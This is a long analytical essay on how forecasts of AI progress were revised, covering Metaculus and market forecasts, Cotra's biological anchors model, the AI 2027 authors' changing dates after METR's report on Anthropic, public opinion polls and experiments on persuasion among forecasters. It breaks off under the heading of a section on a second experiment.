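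The first result was the opposite, with a question that had risen by one point yesterday expected to fall today. Noise is the likely cause. If one stray forecast lifts a median from 60% to 62% and the next brings it back, a rise is followed by a fall even though opinion hasn't changed. Questions with more forecasts should be less affected, and those with the most did show some momentum, with a correlation of about 0.1 judged by eye. At that strength, a ten-point rise yesterday predicts a one-point rise today. The author repeated the calculation over longer gaps, used a regression to estimate the result for a question with many forecasts, and found no momentum after two days. He concluded that he had to "torture the data" to find even this much.

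This is good evidence against delays of a few days, but the test would miss a crowd that takes months to absorb news. Suppose a forecast should rise by ten points at once but instead rises by 0.1 points a day for 100 days, with random daily changes of about one point. The gradual rise would add only about 0.01 to the correlation. The test also left out questions about dates, so it doesn't show whether the crowd was slow to revise its AGI forecast.

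A reader asked whether the author had used log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, in which a move from 1% to 2% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%. He replied that the martingale property applies to probabilities, and another reader proved that it generally fails for log-odds. The worked example from earlier sections shows why. A forecaster at 20% has a 28% chance of rising to 43% and a 72% chance of falling to 11%. The average probability stays at 20%, but the log-odds start at −1.39 and average −1.58 afterwards. For small revisions, the expected change in log-odds is approximately

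½ · [1/(1 − p)² − 1/p²] · (average squared change in p)

This is negative below 50% and positive above it. So in a test that pooled many questions, rational forecasts below 50% would tend to fall on both days and those above 50% would tend to rise on both, which would look like momentum.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* used data from March 2023 to apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to the second half of each question's life, and could not reject rational updating. But it averaged the p-values of separate questions, and a test on a single question can rarely reject rational updating. The 199 AI questions had a combined movement of about 4.4, enough for the pooled test that Augenblick and Rabin recommend. Judging by the averages, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 50% on AI questions and 25% on all 5,335 questions. These figures have no margin of error, so they aren't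 conclusive, but they suggest that the crowd's forecasts moved too much rather than too little.

### The record on resolved questions

The same analysis found that the crowd had done worse on AI than on other subjects. It counted 2,337 resolved questions in total, 50 of them about AI. Brier scores apply only to yes-or-no questions, which reduces the numbers:

| Questions | Number scored | Crowd's Brier score |
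|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,374 | 0.151 |
| AI | 33 | 0.230 |
| AI, in Metaculus's own study | 64 | 0.207 |

A year before 13 AI questions resolved, the crowd's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.254, no better than the 0.25 from always answering 50% (lower is better). The crowd scored 0.145 on 334 questions about all subjects.

Metaculus (2023) disputed the claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", arguing that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. In its simulation, a calibrated crowd would have done worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions almost a quarter of the time. This supports the claim that the crowd was calibrated, but doesn't show that its forecasts were useful. If scores on individual questions typically vary by about 0.2, the standard error for 64 questions is 0.025, so the crowd's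 lead over always forecasting 50% is less than two standard errors.

An algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182 on the same questions. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

The crowd did better on 88 AI questions with numerical answers or dates. Its error was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, on a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. An even spread is easy to beat, though, and the crowd's ranges were probably too narrow. Dillon's earlier study, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that only two of 16 numerical results fell inside the crowd's middle 50% range, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries.

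Dillon also found that the crowd had expected too much progress. Its probabilities implied that about 17 of 41 AI developments would happen by their deadlines, but only 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, there was a 2.5% chance of a shortfall that large, and the chance was higher if the questions weren't independent. For some of the developments that didn't happen, nobody had tried the task. In one case, a system met the technical requirements, but its makers hadn't submitted it to a journal, which the question also required. The questions typically lasted only 77 days, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of AGI.

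### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price acts as the forecast. Manifold, a site that uses play money, has a small market that copies Metaculus's general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In December 2025 the market's expected date was 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median. The gap may exist only because the market reports a mean, which is usually later than the median.

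*Forecasting AGI* reports that Manifold's probability of AGI rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. It argues that this shape is right because, if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it is probably harder to build than people expected, and governments will have had time to restrict it.

Markets reward people for correcting a bad price, but the incentive is weak when the payout is far off. Someone who thinks the 2036 date is wrong may have to tie up their stake for a decade to profit, and could earn a better return on a question that resolves next month.

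## Quantitative models and scenarios revised in public

When the Metaculus date for AGI moves by three years, nobody can tell which belief changed. A published model is better evidence about updating, because its author calculates the date from separate inputs, such as the price of computing power. If the author later revises the date, readers can see which input changed and by how much, and judge whether the evidence justified the change. Readers can also check the inputs against measurements long before the forecast resolves.

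### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Scott Alexander explained the method in a 2022 review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra started from the amount of computation a human brain does. She then estimated how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a neural network that does as much. Call this requirement R. Three trends bring it within reach: companies spend more on a training run (S dollars), each dollar buys more arithmetic operations (C), and better methods get more out of each operation (A, which is 1 in 2020). Someone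 can afford to train transformative AI once

S × C × A ≥ R

Forecasters call the left-hand side effective compute.

R is the hardest part to estimate, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, the "biological anchors". Some of them differ in whether the network has to learn tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. In the most extreme, R is all the computation that animal brains did during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. She also left a 20% chance that scaling up 2020 methods wouldn't work with any realistic amount of computation. The resulting median was about 2050.

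### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier forecast for 2036 was 15%, so the odds had tripled. She calculated this herself in a footnote, which very few forecasters do.

Her most important reason was that she no longer thought AI would need to do as much. In 2020 she had assumed that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough. If building an AI scientist would take the field ten more years, AI that made the field's work ten times faster could cut that to one. She also thought AI could learn this kind of research from short tasks, which take less computation to train on.

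Cotra also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of almost ten. At the growth rate her report expected, about 3.6-fold a year, that error equals a little under two years of growth. Some benchmarks had also improved faster than forecasters expected, but she wasn't sure how much weight to give this.

Most of the ten-year shift therefore didn't come from new data. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra as saying the changes came mostly "from thinking about things more" and from talking to people. The arguments that changed her mind were largely available in 2020, so the revision shows more about how unsettled her first estimate was than about how she responds to evidence.

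Cotra also described opposing pressures on her own judgement. A large revision makes people doubt the earlier work, which could lead her to update too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early.

A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked, rightly as it turned out, whether it still assumed that training methods double in efficiency every two and a half years, since newer data suggested a doubling about every year.

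### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander returned to the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Crox graded researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which added AI's own contribution to AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The two versions made similar assumptions about growth.

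| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. They ignored the growing length of training runs and were badly wrong about efficiency.

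A simple calculation shows how much each error matters. Alexander puts the gap in effective compute between 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows g-fold every year, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀ g years. At 3.6-fold growth AGI arrives around 2042, and at 10.7-fold growth around 2032. Correcting only the efficiency of training methods gives 2033, so that input accounts for nearly all of the difference. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so fast. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

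Cotra had based her efficiency figure mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimize for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the measured rate of progress varies about tenfold depending on the task, and is slower on easy tasks such as matching this classifier. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have brought the simple estimate forward only to 2038.

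She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, but she didn't widen her forecast enough to account for that. She gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as most forecasters in the field now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had pointed out that the forecast was too narrow because the model used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. A range from 1.3-fold to 3-fold for efficiency alone would have spread the simple estimate over nine years.

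### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. In a 2022 review excerpted in *Bio Anchors*, Alexander picked out what he saw as Yudkowsky's two most persuasive arguments. One is that the brain's computing power is no guide to what AI needs, because AI may work quite differently. The other is that AI advances through unpredictable paradigm shifts, which a smooth efficiency trend can't represent. Both arguments mainly make the forecast more uncertain. But Yudkowsky also claimed the forecast date was too late, because if current methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

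Alexander now thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than the report forecast, but mostly wrong about why. It came sooner because existing methods improved quickly, not because a new paradigm replaced them. Removing the strange, extreme anchors also barely changes the forecast date, because they cancel out.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes both points. It argues that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let AI improve without the usual hundredfold increase in training computation between generations. It also argues that an economist's growth forecast that included the Second Coming at one extreme and an alien landing at the other would not be reassuring just because the two cancelled out. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it adds little compared with the many orders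 of magnitude still to come from training.

The post also explains when rough multiplication works. If someone multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4 or 5. An error in a growth rate compounds because it recurs every year. Assuming 1.3-fold annual growth when the truth is 3-fold produces an error of about 4,000-fold in ten years. The biological anchors model went wrong because of this kind of error, not because of its biology. Yudkowsky's warning about building precise estimates on things one doesn't understand still applies, but to the growth rate rather than the input he attacked.

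*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* also argues that nobody knows how to describe a set of designs that is small enough to search and includes one capable of AGI. Without such a description, even the computation used by evolution may not be an upper limit on what developing AGI would take. Fast progress hasn't answered this objection.

One of Alexander's commenters suggested that if the efficiency figure had been right, Cotra might have adjusted other inputs to keep her forecast at a respectable date like 2050. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study of efficiency existed. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, in which she found about five other ways to reach an earlier date. The revision shows that she had room to adjust her forecast, but it doesn't show that she did so to make the date look respectable.

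### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027*, month by month, how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030.

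In December 2025 the group published a new model that forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system that a leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. This milestone is slightly easier than Lifland's earlier one.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
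| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December dates were later than the 2025 model's mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues changed several inputs to their forecast. Because of METR's revised time horizons and results from new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

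These two changes can be compared roughly by supposing that the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours, a working year has 2,000 hours and the horizon doubles at a steady rate. A three-year horizon is then 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to a one-year horizon cuts the time to 42 months. So about three-quarters of the 24-month reduction comes from the trend, which METR can measure, and a quarter from a judgement about how good a coder has to be. In the actual model, progress also accelerates, so its dates are earlier.

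In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on company revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

wait = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo used u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. But uplift today is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up, which would give September 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. An uplift of 1.04 would give spring 2030.

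Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and a note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the authors may have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed. They also agreed that their forecasts would assume no one deliberately slows AI down. Some had already assumed this and others hadn't thought about it, so a little of the shift to earlier dates may come from clarifying the question.

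### The November revision

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

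Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

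Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

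### Grading the scenario's pace

The authors have also tried to measure how closely events follow *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave each quantity a "pace of progress", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In its simplest form this is

pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that its value would reach $500 billion in June, but this happened in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at $20 billion against $18 billion.

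In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide. The two approaches can differ when some categories contain many more predictions than others. For example, if four predictions about computing power are on schedule (a score of 1), one about benchmarks is at 0.5 and one about uplift is at 0.2, the six predictions average 0.78 but the three categories average 0.57. Averaging by category makes sense if the four predictions about computing power amount to the same prediction.

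This choice affects the forecast. Kokotajlo estimates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%.

By July new data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August estimate was 70% to 90%. The August figure isn't directly comparable with February's because it excludes old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of those was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. Dropping predictions whose date has passed is reasonable for measuring current speed, but it also removes some of the errors from the average.

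A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centers, and that uplift (AI's contribution to research speed), which matters more, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. In November the scenario's team calculated that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. The change from far behind to well ahead within nine months must be partly due to how poorly uplift can be measured.

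### Following the evidence or chasing it

In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Forecasters who respond well to mixed evidence would do this, but so would forecasters who overreact to the latest evidence. Because medians don't obey the martingale property, we can't tell from the dates alone which the group did, and its stated reasons are more helpful.

The April change in doubling times looks like good updating. Both men were responding to measurements, and their doubling times stayed longer than METR's latest estimate of about three months. The cut in the required horizon is more doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6's fit with the faster trend had already brought the date forward, and Kokotajlo then cited the same model as a reason to lower the required horizon. This is legitimate only if he also learned from using the model that AI with a given horizon is more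 useful in practice than he had thought.

Lifland's November revision was much larger than it looks in a joint announcement. His August forecast gave an automated coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, which implies about 18% by the end of 2027. An AI that replaces all researchers is harder to build, so he can't have given that a higher chance. Raising that chance from 18% to above 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 4.5. The revisions by AI researchers in 2023 and by the Metaculus crowd in 2026 needed a ratio of about 2.

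Whether METR's findings were that strong depends on how far Lifland and colleagues trusted their own model. Suppose a forecaster thinks a report like METR's is six times as likely if AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold as it is otherwise. A forecaster who started with the model's 4% probability of that speed-up should raise it to 20%, while one who started at 15% to allow for mistakes in the model should raise it to about 51%. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only the model's runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. But this treats an uncertain estimate as a fact and relies on the most extreme few percent of runs from a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, don't depend on those runs and are better support for the new forecast.

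In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people updated too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. Anthropic could have made progress 1.24 times as fast just by doubling the growth of the computing power it uses for experiments. He also doubts the large speed-ups that staff reported. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even if AI automates AI research, METR's evidence doesn't bear on whether this quickly leads to AI that is better than people at everything else.

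Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the updates were in the right direction but that some went too far. He puts the chance of an AI that can replace all researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He mainly complains that many people should have updated months earlier: "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" This is Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating, since anyone who expected METR to confirm what the companies were already reporting had no reason to wait for its report before updating.

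Forecasters could answer that complaint by writing down in advance what they would conclude from each possible result. If they had published in August the dates they would give if METR reported a speed-up of 1.1, 1.4 or 2, readers could have checked that the possible revisions balanced out. They can still do this for the next measurement. If Anthropic's pace falls back to 1.2 times the old rate in 2027, a forecaster who moved their dates years earlier because of a high estimate should move them much later again.

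## What the public expected

Some polls about AI ask people to forecast when something will happen or how likely it is. Others ask what AI can do today. Most ask how people feel about AI, and those answers can't be checked against later events.

In October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People could say this because they expect superhuman AI within five years, or because they dislike their bank's chatbot. A month earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but someone could be concerned whether they thought the chance was 1% or 50%. Answers also depend on the options offered, although Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared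 five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

People's feelings about AI are also a poor guide to their forecasts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel and the accompanying public sample about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 42% expected a positive effect, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were the most positive, although they expected AI to have slightly less impact than the experts did.

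Even a question about the future may be impossible to score. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans in November whether AI would solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The question has no deadline, so a "yes" can never be proved wrong. Anyone who answered "no" was arguably wrong already, because a Millennium Prize problem had been solved two months earlier.

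### Forecasts that can be scored

Both experts and superforecasters beat a public comparison group in the 2022 tournament. According to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with its organisers, this group consisted of college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered only some of the questions. They were better educated than the public as a whole, so their results probably make the public look better at forecasting than it is. But they answered a survey, whereas the tournament's participants had months to research and debate their forecasts, so part of the gap may come from effort. The comparison also covers climate and nuclear questions, so it doesn't show that the public was especially bad at forecasting AI.

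The public can forecast quite well when researchers pool its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a leaderboard of forecasts on general questions. The median public forecast once ranked second, behind superforecasters and ahead of every AI model. A year later, AI models had pushed it down to 22nd.

The expert panel provides better evidence about AI, because the public sample answered the same AI questions as the experts.

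| Question | Public median | Expert median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | Possibly reached already |

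The public's forecasts for FrontierMath were even further off than the experts', but the two groups gave similar forecasts for the time horizon at the end of 2026. The survey gave everyone the current figure of 1.5 hours, and most people seem to have roughly doubled it.

The public's median for eight-hour tasks was 2037, which is much harder to defend. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two medians imply that the horizon would double in eight months and then take about seven years to double again. At the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight by February 2027. It may already have reached eight hours. If the working week that METR reported in November is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the simplest form of METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

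Careless answers don't seem to explain why the public expected less progress than experts did. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who had been inaccurate, and neither group systematically expected more progress. The public's forecasts also overlap a great deal with the experts'. Murphy and colleagues' figures imply that a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

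### Nine months of revision

The panel is also the best evidence on whether the public changed its mind. On the ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, the average among members of the public who answered both times rose by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters. The gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

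People who start out sceptical should move less in response to the same evidence, so the small rise in the public's average, from 7.18 to 7.25, does not necessarily show that they ignored it. Suppose everyone is assigning probabilities to just two outcomes, fast progress at level 9 and slow progress at level 7. The public's probability of fast progress then rose from 9% to 12.5%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The experts' probability rose from 43% to 53%, which takes a ratio of about 1.5. On these assumptions, the public gave the evidence almost the same weight as the experts did, and only the superforecasters, with a ratio of 2.4, gave it much more.

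The result depends on where the slow world is placed on the scale. If it is at level 6.5, the public's ratio falls to 1.15 and the experts' to 1.4, so the public looks less responsive than the experts. The rise of 0.07 is also imprecise. If individual answers typically changed by half a point, a sample of 200 people would have a margin of error of about 0.07, so the true change could have been anywhere from zero to about 0.14.

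### Surveys that ask for dates

The Sentience Institute's survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) has asked Americans since 2021 when they expect sentient AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the first three rounds, which surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021 and about 1,100 to 1,200 people in each of two rounds in 2023. The survey defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. The researchers balanced each sample to match the census. They excluded anyone who had taken part before, so the survey can't show whether individuals revised their forecasts.

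In 2023 the median respondent expected sentient AI in five years, which *Public opinion on AI safety* presents as sooner than in 2021. Anthis and colleagues also report that timelines shortened, but they give five years as the median for 2021 as well. Timelines can shorten in their analysis without the median changing, because they tested the change in the mean, which can fall a long way if fewer people name a date centuries ahead. If the median was five years both times, the median respondent's expected date moved from late 2026 to spring 2028.

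For the second survey in 2023, Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives median forecasts of two years until AGI and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. AI researchers that autumn forecast high-level machine intelligence much later, in 2047. The typical American in 2023 apparently expected superintelligence by 2028, which is also hard to reconcile with the public's answers on the expert panel. In 2026, the panel's typical public respondent didn't expect AI to do a day's programming reliably until 2037.

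The most likely reason is that the AIMS survey didn't define the three terms. Someone who takes "artificial general intelligence" to mean a chatbot that can talk about anything is likely to give an early date. About 19% of respondents in 2023 thought that some existing AI was already sentient, so many people took a generous view of existing AI. The two-year forecast for AGI ran out in mid-2025, but without a definition nobody can say whether it was wrong. These surveys therefore don't show that the public was ahead of the researchers, though the panel's results alone aren't enough to conclude that it is always behind them.

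An earlier survey, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, had more useful questions. Respondents received a definition of the milestone and instructions to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. They estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey team combined the answers using the same method as Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of AI researchers, but the milestone was easier than the one in that survey, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

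### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), this was the hardest of eight tasks, which started with everyday emails. Both groups estimated when AI would be technically able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it that way. They largely agreed about what AI could already do.

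The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. Two people can agree that AI handles three-hour tasks today, yet their forecasts of the task length it will handle in 2030 will differ more than a hundredfold if one expects that length to double every 210 days and the other every seven years. The groups don't seem to disagree about how the economy works. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was about equally strong in each group.

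Anthropic's staff and the public do differ about how useful AI is now. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Both groups may be right, because Anthropic's staff have unusually good access to AI and many do work that suits it. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

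The gap between 39% and 91% may also exaggerate how far apart the two groups are, because these are shares of people, not probabilities. Suppose everyone who thinks a Nobel-level discovery is more likely than not answers yes, and probabilities within each group vary around the average with a standard deviation of 15 points. An average probability of 46% would then produce 39% yes answers, and an average of 70% would produce 91%. The poll would show a 52-point gap even though the average probabilities differed by only 24 points.

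Both samples have weaknesses. The 10,980 US adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, which leaves out anyone who doesn't use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Counting these respondents as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The researchers didn't weight the internal poll of 1,334 staff, and people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join Anthropic. The question can't resolve until 2030, so the 91% is not yet evidence that the staff have better judgement.

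The polling company repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, and the 39% rose to 44%. With samples this large, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a five-point rise, but this was the answer that moved most, and the largest of several changes is usually partly luck. AI also solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. In the same weeks, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found attitudes shifting too. But the growth rate implied by the public's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%, so people may have become more impressed by AI in science without expecting much more from it elsewhere.

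### Why the public may have revised so little

Lack of contact with AI is no longer enough to explain why the public expects less progress than insiders do. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. But someone who started using a chatbot this spring knows how good it is without having seen how quickly it improved, and has probably never given it a task that only the newest models can do. This fits the Anthropic results well, since people with this kind of experience would agree with insiders about what AI can do now but expect it to improve less.

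Another possibility is that the public sensibly ignores hype. Anyone who has heard for several years that AGI is a year away has good reason to give the next such announcement little weight. That could explain why people don't respond to company leaders' claims, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring measurements. The panel's survey gave respondents METR's figure for the current time horizon, and distrust of chief executives doesn't justify expecting that horizon to take seven years to double. The public's two-year median for AGI also doesn't suggest that people are hard to impress.

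Many people may also have no probability in mind until a survey asks for one. Their answers about human extinction vary too much across surveys and question formats to reflect a single belief. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". In the second AIMS survey of 2023, 48% of respondents agreed that AI was "likely to cause human extinction".

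The public's doubling of 1.5 hours to three and its small movement on the ten-point scale both look like the result of people taking their numbers from the question, for example from the current figure the survey gives them or from the middle of a scale. Only answers of this kind would keep the average still when opinion changes, because random errors would largely cancel.

A bigger poll wouldn't solve this problem. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly. A sample that large keeps the national sampling error under half a percentage point, but the survey tracks attitudes and doesn't control which evidence respondents see between rounds. Measuring how people respond to a particular result requires showing it to a randomly chosen group and not to others.

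## Experiments on what makes forecasters change their minds

Experimenters can give people an argument or a piece of evidence and measure how far their forecasts move.

### Paying people to persuade each other

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters argued about AI risk for four months, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, a broader category, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs", and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

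Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. This pattern need not reflect bias, since someone may simply expect AI to become dangerous late. But these participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. People who expect others to agree with them and find that they don't should revise their forecasts towards the others', unless they think the others' judgement is worthless.

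Participants gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of agreement in comments on the announcement. One doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. This participant knew the rest of the team only as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. If these were the main obstacles, a smaller group with more time and live conversation should have agreed more.

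### A second attempt with 22 people

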